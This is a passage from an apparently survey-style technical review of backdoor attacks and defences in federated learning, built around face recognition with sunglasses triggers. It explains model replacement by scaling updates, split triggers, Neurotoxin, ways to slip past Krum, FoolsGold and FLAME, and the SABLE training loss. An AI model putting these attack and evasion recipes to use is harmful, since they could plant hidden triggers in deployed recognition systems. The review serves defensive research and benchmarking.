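| 50% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | never |

An attacker who takes part in every round still never gets beyond 0.18 if honest clients need the parameter for their own task, but can succeed given enough rounds if they hardly use it.

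Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted near the end of training lasted much longer in the shared model than those planted early, which soon disappeared. Honest updates overwrite a backdoor early in training because they are large and change the model in a common direction, but by the end they mostly cancel out.

The choice of trigger also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In the same experiments, a backdoor triggered by green cars was less durable than one triggered by a striped wall behind the car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the honest clients' pictures more closely, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner.

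### Replacing the model in one round

A client can counter dilution by multiplying its update by a factor $\gamma$ before sending it:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\gamma}{10}(X-w_t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k .$$

With $\gamma=10$, the first two terms add up to $X$, so the shared model becomes the attacker's model plus a tenth of the sum of the honest updates. That sum is small if the honest updates cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the honest updates did not cancel out in its experiments, so it treats $\gamma$ as a number to tune.

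The factor by which an attacker must scale its update to replace the shared model depends on the server's settings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and the server moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of their models. Each update therefore had a weight of one hundredth, so the attacker had to scale its update by 100 to replace the shared model fully.

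The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. After one scaled update, attack success rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, with no effect on clean accuracy. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, scaled updates from 1% of the clients worked as well as unscaled poisoning from 20%. These success rates are weak evidence that the backdoor would work on new pictures of striped cars, because each is based on only three test photographs, which the researchers rotated and cropped into 1,000 versions.

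Scaling makes the attacker's update easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. Suppose every update has length 1 before scaling and honest updates are at right angles to one another, which is nearly what Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured. The nine honest updates then add up to a vector of length 3 and move the shared model by 0.3. The attacker's update moves it by 0.1 without scaling and by 1 when scaled by a factor of ten. However, the scaled update has length 10, while all the others have length 1, so the server could reject it or shorten it. Comparing only the directions of updates would not reveal the scaling, because scaling a vector does not change its direction. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see the length or direction of any individual update.

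Several dishonest clients can split the scaling between them. If two of the ten clients send the same change, each needs to multiply it by only five. In a word-prediction task with 100 clients per round, five dishonest clients reached 50% attack success while keeping the lengths of their updates within the normal range.

Other researchers have found scaling less useful. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that scaling by factors of 5 and 10 raised attack success only slightly and reduced clean accuracy. The results may differ because scaling adds little where unscaled poisoning already works. The same paper describes scaling as difficult in practice because of privacy protections. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes model replacement as less realistic than repeated poisoning.

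### Splitting the trigger among clients

In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut a pixel trigger into four pieces and gave one to each of four dishonest clients. Each client trained only on its own piece, and the attacker used the whole trigger at test time. On handwritten digits, the backdoor still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% when a single client had trained on the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor more effective, more persistent and harder to notice.

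The comparison was uneven because the four clients sent four scaled updates and the single client sent one. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the whole trigger using the same number of attackers. They made this comparison themselves in 875 training runs.

In a close copy of the original set-up on CIFAR-10, attack success was measured 100 rounds after the last dishonest update. Four clients with one piece of the trigger each scored 8.5 percentage points higher than one client that attacked once, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But four clients with the whole trigger scored 22.8 points higher than that single client, and one client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger. The original attack's advantage therefore came mainly from the number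 of dishonest updates.

In the other experiments, too, adding attackers raised average success in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed average success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally.

The effect of splitting the trigger seems to depend on where the pieces are. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, splitting weakened the attack by 9.6 points when the pieces were close together, as in the original attack, but strengthened it by 16.6 points when they were in the four corners of the image. Xie and colleagues had found that corner placement worked badly, but they used scaled updates, so the effect of layout is not settled. Corner pieces would also be hard to wear on a real face.

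Splitting the trigger also makes the model respond more strongly to single pieces. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. This could work against an attacker who splits a trigger into worn objects. If one client trained on a hat and another on sunglasses, either might activate the backdoor alone, so honest users would set it off more often. Lian and colleagues did not test triggers made of worn objects.

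*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) describes a later version of the attack that gives each dishonest client a different combination of trigger pieces, which takes 14 dishonest clients when there are four pieces. On CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues found that this scored 1.0 point higher than giving all 14 clients the whole trigger when the attack ended, and 9.1 points higher after 100 honest rounds. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 added 48.7 and 58.2 points at those two times.

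### Parameters that honest clients seldom change

An attacker can also make a backdoor last longer by placing it where honest training is unlikely to overwrite it. In the single-parameter example, this means moving from the first row of the table towards the last. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a small share of a network's parameters accounts for most of the change in an honest update. The attacker identifies these parameters from the previous round's update, leaves them unchanged and trains the backdoor into the rest.

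Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. In a word-prediction task with 8,000 simulated devices, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds, while one planted with Neurotoxin lasted 67. Across ten text and image tasks, Neurotoxin made backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases.

In some of the image tasks, the attacker relabelled ordinary pictures of one class, which amounts to label flipping. In others, the attacker mislabelled unusual pictures, such as aeroplanes of one airline. None of these tasks used a pasted or worn trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about sunglasses. Lian and colleagues tried their own version of the attack with a pixel trigger, and it did worse than a plain attack by one client, though they caution that it may not match the tuned original.

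The method also needs an attacker who keeps taking part in training. The dishonest devices in these experiments sent at least 40 poisoned updates, and the attacker had to know how the shared model had just changed, which a phone that takes part only once cannot know.

### Staying close to the shared model

If the server looks for unusual updates, the attacker can make an ordinary-looking update part of the training goal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with the loss

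$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}} .$$

The first part is small when the model handles both clean and triggered inputs as the attacker wants. The second measures how unusual the model would look to the server, for example by its distance from the current shared model. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the update harder to detect but leaves less freedom to learn the backdoor. Keeping the model close to the shared one also makes the update small, and averaging still reduces it to a tenth, so the attacker needs more rounds or more clients.

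In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also penalise the distance between the local and the shared model, and they recompute the trigger as training proceeds. They choose the trigger that most changes the model's output when added to a picture, so that honest training on clean pictures interferes less with the backdoor. This suits a digital pattern better than a worn accessory, because an attacker cannot alter a pair of sunglasses each time the model changes.

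### Non-IID data help and hinder the attacker

An attacker needs varied clean data to build a precise backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a pixel pattern that should work on any picture, the attacker needed 20,000 clean images, compared with 640 for backdoors based on unusual cars. With fewer images, the model overfitted and classified most pictures as birds, with or without the pattern. The problem is extreme on a phone that holds only its owner's face, so the attacker would have to add other people's faces from public collections or a generator.

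A bad update stands out less when clients hold different data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training a model that was already 91% accurate and tested what each client sent back. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected every poor model would lose much of the honest training. Updates from phones that each hold one person's face would probably vary even more.

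An attacker may also need to scale its update less when clients' data differ. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that the scaling factor has to be larger when the data are more alike, probably because the clients' updates then push the model in the same direction and do not cancel. A dishonest company with thousands of faces would find the backdoor easier to build than an attacker with a single phone would, but its poisoned update might be easier to detect if the other clients' updates vary less.

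### Tests under common settings

The original experiments differ in how many clients were dishonest, how often they took part and whether they scaled their updates, so their success rates are not comparable. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented many of the attacks and ran them under the same conditions. It contains no face data, and its image sets are CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and two collections of handwritten characters, MNIST and FEMNIST.

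In the main test, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, the server picked clients at random, and no client scaled its updates. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack. On CIFAR-10, ten of 100 clients took part in each round. On average one was dishonest, as in the worked example, although about a third of the rounds would have had none.

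The table shows results with plain FedAvg. Attack success is the average percentage over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and lifespan is in rounds.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| Patch split among clients (DBA) | 37.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unusual pictures with a wrong label | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
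| Patch optimised during training (A3FL) | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

The attack with the fixed patch shows that averaging alone does not stop a persistent attacker who controls a tenth of the clients. That is a very large share for a network of phones; Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could control less than 1% of the devices.

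DBA did worse than the fixed patch on both datasets, the opposite of the original result. BackFed attributes this to its random selection of clients, whereas the original experiments with repeated poisoning included all the dishonest clients in every round. When BackFed also included them all in every round, DBA became more successful and lasted longer.

The two optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA, look the strongest, but part of their success comes from acting as adversarial examples rather than from a backdoor. Such triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any client had poisoned it.

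Scaled updates remained very effective against plain FedAvg. When dishonest clients took part in only one round and used model replacement with a fixed patch, the attack's average success rate was 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters.

Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the dishonest clients trained on the same data. With different data, each client avoided a different set of parameters, and together they changed more of the ones that honest clients use. Phone owners who colluded would have this problem unless they shared their pictures.

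The server's learning rate sets how far the shared model moves towards the clients' average in each round. At a high rate, the fixed-patch backdoor took hold faster but also faded sooner once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, it took longer both to plant and to disappear. The team recommends a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

Errors in the experiments also made some of the original results too favourable. The team found that Neurotoxin's experiments had used the same data to train and test the backdoor. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. The abstract of a revised version of *BackFed* reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their published performance.

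## Defences at the server

Each client sends the server a model update, which is a vector of numbers, but not the face images used to compute it. Any defence at this stage therefore has to separate poisoned updates from honest ones by properties such as their length or their distance from one another. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below used federated training with a fixed set of classes and data that did not include faces.

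### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping limits the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version that also adds noise.

1. The server computes the length of every update and takes the median, $S$.
2. It shortens each longer update to length $S$ without changing its direction: $\hat\delta_i=\delta_i/\max(1,\|\delta_i\|/S)$.
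3. It adds up the results and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every parameter of the sum.
4. It divides by the number of clients and applies the result to the shared model.

Clipping counters model replacement by removing the extra length that scaling gives an update. The attacker can still send poisoned updates of ordinary length over many rounds, but needs more of them. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, Shi and colleagues found that an attacker with 1% of the clients could plant a backdoor almost perfectly without clipping, but needed about 10% with it. Controlling 10% of the clients is hard in a network of phones, but any single member of a ten-company consortium already does.

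The noise is meant to weaken the backdoor, but it also affects everything else the model has learned. In tests on retinal photographs, Shi and colleagues found that noise with $\sigma$ below 0.01 lowered attack success by only 1 to 4 percentage points. At $\sigma=0.1$ the backdoor stopped working, but clean accuracy fell by nearly 45 points.

The size of the noise suggests why it reduces accuracy so much. With $d$ parameters and $n$ clients, the noise in the averaged update has length about $\sigma S\sqrt d/n$. For 25 million parameters, ten clients and $\sigma=0.1$, that is $50S$, while the average of the clipped updates cannot be longer than $S$. With 1,000 clients per round, the noise would shrink to $0.5S$. Adding noise is therefore much more practical for a large network of phones than for a few companies.

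### Removing outliers

In Trimmed Mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately, discards a set number of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest.

With Krum, the server compares whole updates, assuming that at most $f$ of $n$ clients are dishonest. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ closest other updates. It then applies only the update with the lowest total to the shared model. MultiKrum removes the $f$ updates with the highest totals and averages the rest.

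A model with two parameters and five clients illustrates both rules. Suppose the first parameter is used for ordinary recognition and a positive change to the second plants a backdoor. Clients A to D are honest, and their changes to the second parameter cancel out. Client E is dishonest and sends an obvious outlier, $(8, 40)$, in the first version of the example and an update near the honest ones, $(8, 2)$, in the second. With $f=1$, each client's Krum score is the sum of the two smallest squared distances from its update to the others.

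| Client | Change to parameter 1 | Change to parameter 2 | Krum score, E far away | Krum score, E nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 100 | 69 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 52 | 33 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 72 | 25 |
| D | 16 | −3 | 156 | 141 |
| E (dishonest) | 8 | 40, then 2 | 2,930 | 18 |

In the first version, B's closest neighbours are C, at a squared distance of $4^2+2^2=20$, and A, at $4^2+4^2=32$. B's score of 52 is the lowest, so Krum applies B's update. In the second version, E has the lowest score. The next table shows how far each rule moves the second parameter, which should stay at 0.

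| Rule | E far away | E nearby |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 8.00 | 0.40 |
| Norm clipping, no noise | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Trimmed Mean, one value cut at each end | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Krum | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| MultiKrum | 0.00 | 1.25 |

All four defences greatly reduce the damage from the outlier, but they do worse than plain averaging against the nearby update. Trimmed Mean discards the values 3 and −3, both from honest clients, and keeps the attacker's 2, which then counts for a third of the average instead of a fifth. Krum applies E's update in full because E placed it in the middle of the group. MultiKrum discards the update from D, an honest client with unusual data. A change of 2 is small compared with 40, but the attacker can repeat it every round.

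### When every honest client is an outlier

The honest updates in the example surround a common centre, but updates from clients that each hold a different person's face may not. As an extreme case, suppose ten clients send updates of length 1, each at right angles to all the others. The squared distance between any two updates is then 2, so the updates form no cluster from which an outlier could be distinguished.

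A lone attacker can exploit this by halving the length of its update. Its squared distance to each honest update becomes $1+0.25=1.25$. With $f=1$, Krum adds up seven squared distances for each update, so the attacker scores $7\times1.25=8.75$ and an honest client scores $1.25+6\times2=13.25$. Krum therefore selects the poisoned update, even though the server assumed the correct number of attackers.

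Two attackers who send identical updates do not need to shorten them to avoid removal. With $f=2$, the server adds up six distances for each client. Each attacker scores $0+5\times2=10$ and each honest client scores 12, so MultiKrum would remove two honest clients. Real updates from face clients will have more in common than the updates in this example, since they all improve the same embedding network, but how much more is an open question.

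Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, observed the same failure with handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held one digit, and the attacker added fake clients that shared one goal. MultiKrum did especially badly, even though the researchers gave it the true number of fake clients. The honest updates varied more than the fake ones, so MultiKrum removed honest clients. The median and Trimmed Mean also failed as the number of fake clients grew.

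Giving the server its own clean data does not solve the problem. The earlier paper on the same work, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested a rule for rejecting any update that makes the model worse on a validation set. Each client held only one digit, and training on one digit makes the model worse at the other nine, so nine of the ten honest clients received negative scores. An update from a phone that trains on its owner's face would probably score just as badly on a varied set of people.

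### FoolsGold and its test on faces

Fung and colleagues developed FoolsGold, which penalises clients whose updates are too similar to each other. This is based on the assumption that fake clients with a common goal send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not.

1. The server adds up all the updates a client has sent so far, which evens out random variation between rounds.
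2. For every pair of clients it computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of these sums. It can give more weight to the parameters that matter most for the output.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other, $v_i$. If $v_j>v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest client that happens to resemble a fake one.
4. Each client receives the weight $\alpha_i=1-\max_j c_{ij}$, and the server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
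5. A final function pushes the weights towards 0 or 1:

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right),$$

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at its ends. The formula is printed this way, but the accompanying description has the function centred at 0.5, which implies that the 0.5 belongs outside the factor $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$ the two versions agree. A client whose similarity to another is above about 0.62 then gets no weight at all, if the largest weight was already close to 1.

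FoolsGold does not require the server to guess the number of attackers, and additional fake clients make the similarity between their updates easier to detect. However, it misses a single dishonest client, because no other client sends similar updates. It also does not detect scaling, because it compares only the direction of updates. It therefore needs to be combined with another defence. On handwritten digits, FoolsGold and MultiKrum together stopped five fake clients and a simultaneous model replacement attack, which neither defence could do alone.

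Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on closed-set face identification using VGGFace2. This is one of the few evaluations of a federated defence on face recognition.

| | Face experiment |
|---|---|
| People | 10, the most frequent in the dataset |
| Pictures | 7,380, with 30% kept for testing |
| Honest clients | 10, each holding one person in the main runs |
| Fake clients | 1, 5, or 25 in five groups with different goals |
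| Networks | SqueezeNet and VGGNet11, both pretrained on ordinary pictures |
| Attack | one person's pictures labelled as another's |
| Trigger | none |
| Attack rate with five fake clients | 0% to 1.2% |
| Clean accuracy | shown only as bars in a chart, without figures |

The attack rate is the share of the first person's test pictures that the model identifies as the second person. The range covers 25 combinations in which the honest and fake clients' data overlapped to different degrees. Fung and colleagues state that the rate always stayed below 1%, but their results for faces include one rate of 1.2%. With roughly 220 test pictures per person, the difference is a picture or two.

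These face experiments only flipped labels and put no trigger in any picture, so they did not test a backdoor in the sense used here. Fung and colleagues did test a trigger, a single white pixel in the corner, but only on handwritten digits. FoolsGold blocked that attack with up to nine fake clients. With only one, however, clean accuracy fell below 80% because the model no longer recognised the target digit properly.

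The face result also lacks an attack rate for the same fake clients without FoolsGold, so the low rate may not be due entirely to the defence. On handwritten digits, two fake clients reached an attack rate of 96.2% without FoolsGold.

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make its fake clients look different from one another by adding a random vector to one client's update and subtracting it from another's, which leaves their sum unchanged. On digit images, this attack worked when the server compared all parameters but failed when it compared only the most important tenth. The attacker can also wait to send poisoned updates until its clients' update histories are sufficiently dissimilar. In one setting, this required at least ten fake clients for each honest client that held the attacked class.

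In the VGGFace2 test, FoolsGold compared only the updates to the network's final layer. Bai and colleagues' FedFace keeps that layer on the clients for privacy, so FoolsGold would have to compare updates to the embedding network instead. No published test seems to show whether that works. A phone that takes part only once also gives FoolsGold no past updates to compare.

### FLAME and FilterFL

FLAME searches for a group of honest clients with similar updates, without fixing the group's size in advance. As Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Illusion*, the server computes the distance between every pair of updates, which gives each client a list of its distances to all the others. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups clients with similar lists. FLAME keeps the largest group and treats everyone outside it as malicious. It clips the remaining updates, averages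 them and adds noise to the result, since a few poisoned updates may remain. Because the worst updates have already been removed, a small amount of noise is supposed to be enough.

The weakness of defences that group clients by their updates is the assumption that honest clients form the largest group. If each phone trains on a different face, the largest group may be a handful of colluding attackers or a random subset of honest clients.

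FilterFL examines what the model has learned rather than where the updates lie. It is based on the idea that a network learns a trigger faster than ordinary features because the trigger always looks the same. The server compares the shared model before and after a round and uses a generative network to produce images of what the model has newly learned. If such an image pushes the model unusually strongly towards one class, the server treats it as a likely trigger and uses it to find and exclude the poisoned models. The method needs no real pictures. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *FilterFL* that it still works when 80% of the clients are malicious, which would defeat any rule that depends on an honest majority.

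In face recognition, it would be hard to tell a trigger from a new person. A client that joins with pictures of someone who always wears the same glasses teaches the model to link the glasses to a name, and the model learns this link quickly and strongly, as it would learn a backdoor. Researchers have tried MultiKrum, FLAME and FilterFL against sunglasses triggers, but only in a model that classifies hair colour.

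### Results with non-IID data

Ye and colleagues compared nine defences that try to exclude malicious clients before averaging, including FLAME and FoolsGold. They used five image datasets, covering objects and handwriting, and one dataset of loan records. In most tests, 30% of the 100 clients were malicious, 25 clients took part in each round, and the attack used a pixel patch split among the malicious clients. A defence counted as successful if it reduced attack success below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

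Different mixes of labels across clients weakened the defences most. Ye and colleagues controlled the mix with a parameter $\alpha$, where a smaller value concentrates each client's pictures in fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, FLAME succeeded at $\alpha=0.5$ but failed below about 0.4, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the backdoor worked 91.87% of the time. FoolsGold failed whenever the label mix differed, with attack success above 92%, because the dishonest clients' data then differed enough from one another to hide their common goal. It worked when clients differed only in image noise or number of pictures.

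Harder tasks also weakened the defences. Nearly all of them failed on CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images. They also failed more often with larger networks. These trends are discouraging for face recognition, which involves many more classes than either dataset.

Attacks were harder to stop when dishonest clients poisoned less of their data or trained on it for fewer passes. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when each dishonest client poisoned a fifth of its data, but succeeded when each poisoned two fifths. In the same setting, FLAME failed when the dishonest clients trained for one pass over their data, but detected them when they trained for three or more.

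The test that most resembles training on phones that each hold one person's face gave each honest client images from a single CIFAR-10 class. The attackers labelled unusual pictures with a wrong class, and only FoolsGold stopped them. Two of the other defences rated the malicious clients as more trustworthy than the honest ones, because the shared model learned more easily from attackers who agreed with each other than from honest clients who had nothing in common.

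Ye and colleagues argue that no detector of this kind can work when every client attaches one label to pictures that no other client has, because nobody else can check whether the label is right. In face recognition, for example, Anna's phone labels pictures of her "Anna", and Ben's labels pictures of strangers in sunglasses "Ben". The labels alone don't show that the second is false. FoolsGold succeeded only because the attackers all trained on similar pictures, and Ye and colleagues expect that adding noise to the updates would defeat it.

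In the BackFed benchmark, Dao and colleagues tested several of the same defences with only 10% of clients dishonest and moderately uneven data ($\alpha=0.5$ on CIFAR-10). The table gives attack success in per cent. The first four columns are for the 300-round attack described earlier, and the last is for attackers who scaled their updates and took part in only one round.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: fixed patch | CIFAR-10: split patch | CIFAR-10: optimised patch (A3FL) | FEMNIST: fixed patch | CIFAR-10: one scaled round |
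|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2 | 37.8 | 96.9 | 65.2 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 90.0 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Trimmed Mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 0.2 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| MultiKrum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 60.5 | – | – |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 99.6 | – | – |

Clipping and Trimmed Mean stop the scaled attack but do little against the patient one, as in the worked example. The fixed patch worked better against Trimmed Mean than against plain averaging (FedAvg). The server's learning rate may explain part of that gap, since a low rate would make a backdoor both slower to plant and longer-lasting. Under FedAvg the backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack, compared with 20 under Trimmed Mean.

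By contrast, Krum withstands the repeated patches but fails against scaled updates on CIFAR-10, because several attackers' scaled updates lie close to one another and so receive low scores. Krum also uses only the lowest-scoring client's update in each round, which in a network of phones would mean training on one person's face at a time.

Dao and colleagues gave MultiKrum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know. With this information, it appears to be the best detector in the table, but it still found only 26% of malicious updates when the fixed patch was used on FEMNIST, compared with 83% on CIFAR-10.

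FLAME did much worse here than in the study by Ye and colleagues, although both used CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.5$ and a split patch. Against the fixed patch, only 4.1% of the updates it excluded were malicious, compared with about 15% if clients had been picked at random in the same rounds. The difference between the studies may come from the number of clients per round, ten here and 25 there, since ten scattered updates offer little to cluster. The $\alpha=0.5$ used in both studies is also close to FLAME's limit at $\alpha=0.4$.

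None of the seven rules in the table had any effect on IBA, which generates its pattern with a trained network. Its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% against each rule. The pattern works partly as an adversarial example, and removing poisoned updates does not remove the model's vulnerability to such examples.

Defences also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In a test on FEMNIST without attackers, FedAvg reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for norm clipping, 72.6% for FLAME, 70.8% for Trimmed Mean and 68.2% for Krum. FoolsGold reached only 10.2%, probably because many honest clients had similar data and it reduced the weight of their updates. This should be less of a problem for phones that each hold one person's face, but it could be worse for companies whose customers overlap.

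### One attacker in rarely used parameters

Shi and colleagues tested defences against their own attack, in which a single dishonest client alters only parameters that honest training seldom changes and that respond strongly to the trigger pictures. These triggers were unmodified pictures from one class with a wrong label. The defence tests mainly used the retina photographs, divided evenly among ten clients, so they do not cover non-IID data.

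Krum easily stopped a single scaled update, but when the attacker sent unscaled updates over many rounds, the model misclassified 94% of the chosen pictures. MultiKrum was even more vulnerable because it accepts more updates per round. FoolsGold detects attackers by the similarity between their updates, and there was only one attacker in this case.

The median did best at first, holding attack success to about 34%. Honest clients hardly change the parameters that the attack alters, so a large change there stands out from the median. Shi and colleagues then modified the attack to penalise the size of the change, and its success rose to 85%. The result illustrates that a defence's first test is weak evidence that it works if the attacker has not yet adapted to it.

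They also tried pruning, which removes the parts of a network that ordinary pictures activate least. Pruning is well suited to countering this attack because the backdoor sits in those parts. Attack success dropped sharply once pruning had removed more than 40% of them. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell clearly, because whoever prunes the model has only one client's pictures for deciding which parts are safe to remove. That decision would be even harder on a phone with pictures of only one face.

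Faces appeared only in the tests of the attack itself. Ten clients trained a recognition model, and each person's pictures belonged to a single client. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in the round of the attack, and by about 46 when the attacker changed the whole network. An operator who could measure accuracy on faces would notice such a drop. To avoid it, the attacker would have to make smaller changes over more rounds, which is also how the attacker got past Krum.

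### The conflict with secure aggregation

Nearly all these defences require the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A's change to a parameter is 3, client B's is −1, and their random number is 57, the server receives 60 and −58. The sum is still 2, but neither value reveals anything about the client that sent it.

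In the five-client example, the server would learn only the total change to the second parameter, 40, which would be the same whether one client sent 40 or five clients sent 8 each. Trimmed Mean would have no individual values to sort, and Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME would have no distances or angles to compare. FilterFL could still generate suspected triggers from the shared model, but it could not identify which client's update to exclude. Both papers on FoolsGold assume no secure aggregation, and BackFed gives the server full access to the updates.

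The simplest solution is to switch off secure aggregation, which lets the server inspect every update but also exposes whatever the update reveals about the faces in the client's data. Other proposals preserve some of this privacy but have different drawbacks.

- **Clipping on the client.** Each client shortens its own update before masking it, and the server adds noise to the sum. A dishonest client can skip the clipping unless it has to supply a cryptographic proof that its update is short enough. Producing such a proof for millions of parameters takes extra computation on every phone.
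- **Small groups.** The server learns the sum for each group of clients and applies a robust rule to the sums. If 10% of clients are dishonest, a random group of ten is free of them only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), so most groups would contain an attacker. In groups of three the figure is 73%, but a sum of three updates hides each person much less well.
- **Two servers.** Each server holds a random-looking share of every update, and together they compute the distances without either seeing the update itself. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs to compare, each across the whole network. The privacy also disappears if the two operators pool their shares.
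- **Protected hardware.** A sealed part of the client's processor can guarantee that the phone runs the proper training code. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* points out that it cannot guarantee honest pictures, so a client could still feed it mislabelled faces.

Honest clients can also run the defence themselves. Ye and colleagues suggest that clients keep part of the model to themselves or adjust the shared model to their own data, which may gradually erase a backdoor. This could suit a phone that only has to recognise its owner. It would not suit a building with many doors if each door ended up with a different embedding network, because a reference stored at one door would no longer be comparable with a face captured at another.

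Zhu, Mao and colleagues, in *Fend for Yourself! Backdoor Purification in Federated Graph Learning*, apply a similar approach to data about networks of connected items. Each honest client cleans the model it downloads, using what it learned in earlier rounds as a reference for normal behaviour. The method doesn't require trusting a server with the updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation, but it does require clients that have taken part before. A phone that holds only its owner's face would also have little to test the model on, because the backdoor may appear only when a stranger puts on the sunglasses.

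## Sunglasses and masks as triggers in federated training

In 2026, three researchers at Purdue University published two studies of federated learning backdoors triggered by sunglasses or face masks. The first introduced an attack called SABLE (Semantics-Aware Backdoor for LEarning in federated settings). The second, *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), varied the colour of the accessory.

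Both studies used portraits from CelebA, but neither tested face recognition. The shared model classified hair as black, blond, brown or grey. The attacker aimed to make it output a chosen hair colour, which is much easier than making a model output a particular person's identity.

### How SABLE trains the backdoor

The SABLE experiment had eight clients with 1,000 portraits each, and two of the clients were dishonest. The four hair colours were balanced overall, but each client had an uneven mix. For each dishonest client, the researchers used MGIE, an AI tool that edits pictures from written instructions, to add sunglasses to 300 portraits, and labelled the results "black hair". The client also kept the originals, so it had pairs showing the same person with and without sunglasses.

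In local training, a dishonest client minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{mal}}=L_{\text{pair}}+L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{trig}}+\lambda_{\text{sep}}L_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}} .$$

The first three terms are ordinary classification losses. For a pair showing a blond woman, $L_{\text{pair}}$ is small when the model labels the original "blond" and the edited version "black". The two pictures are otherwise almost the same, so the model can get both labels right only by responding to the sunglasses or to some other trace of the edit. $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{trig}}$ are the corresponding losses for clean and triggered pictures outside the pairs. Training on the clean pictures keeps the model accurate, which helps hide the attack.

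The feature separation term uses $\phi(x)$, the list of numbers that the network computes for a picture $x$ just before its final layer. With $x'$ as the version of $x$ with sunglasses, it is

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\max\{0,\ \delta-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2\}.$$

With a margin $\delta$ of 1 and a squared distance of 0.3 between the two lists, the loss would be 0.7. Once the squared distance exceeds 1, the loss is zero. This term moves triggered pictures away from their originals but not in any particular direction. The classification terms then draw them towards the pictures of black-haired people.

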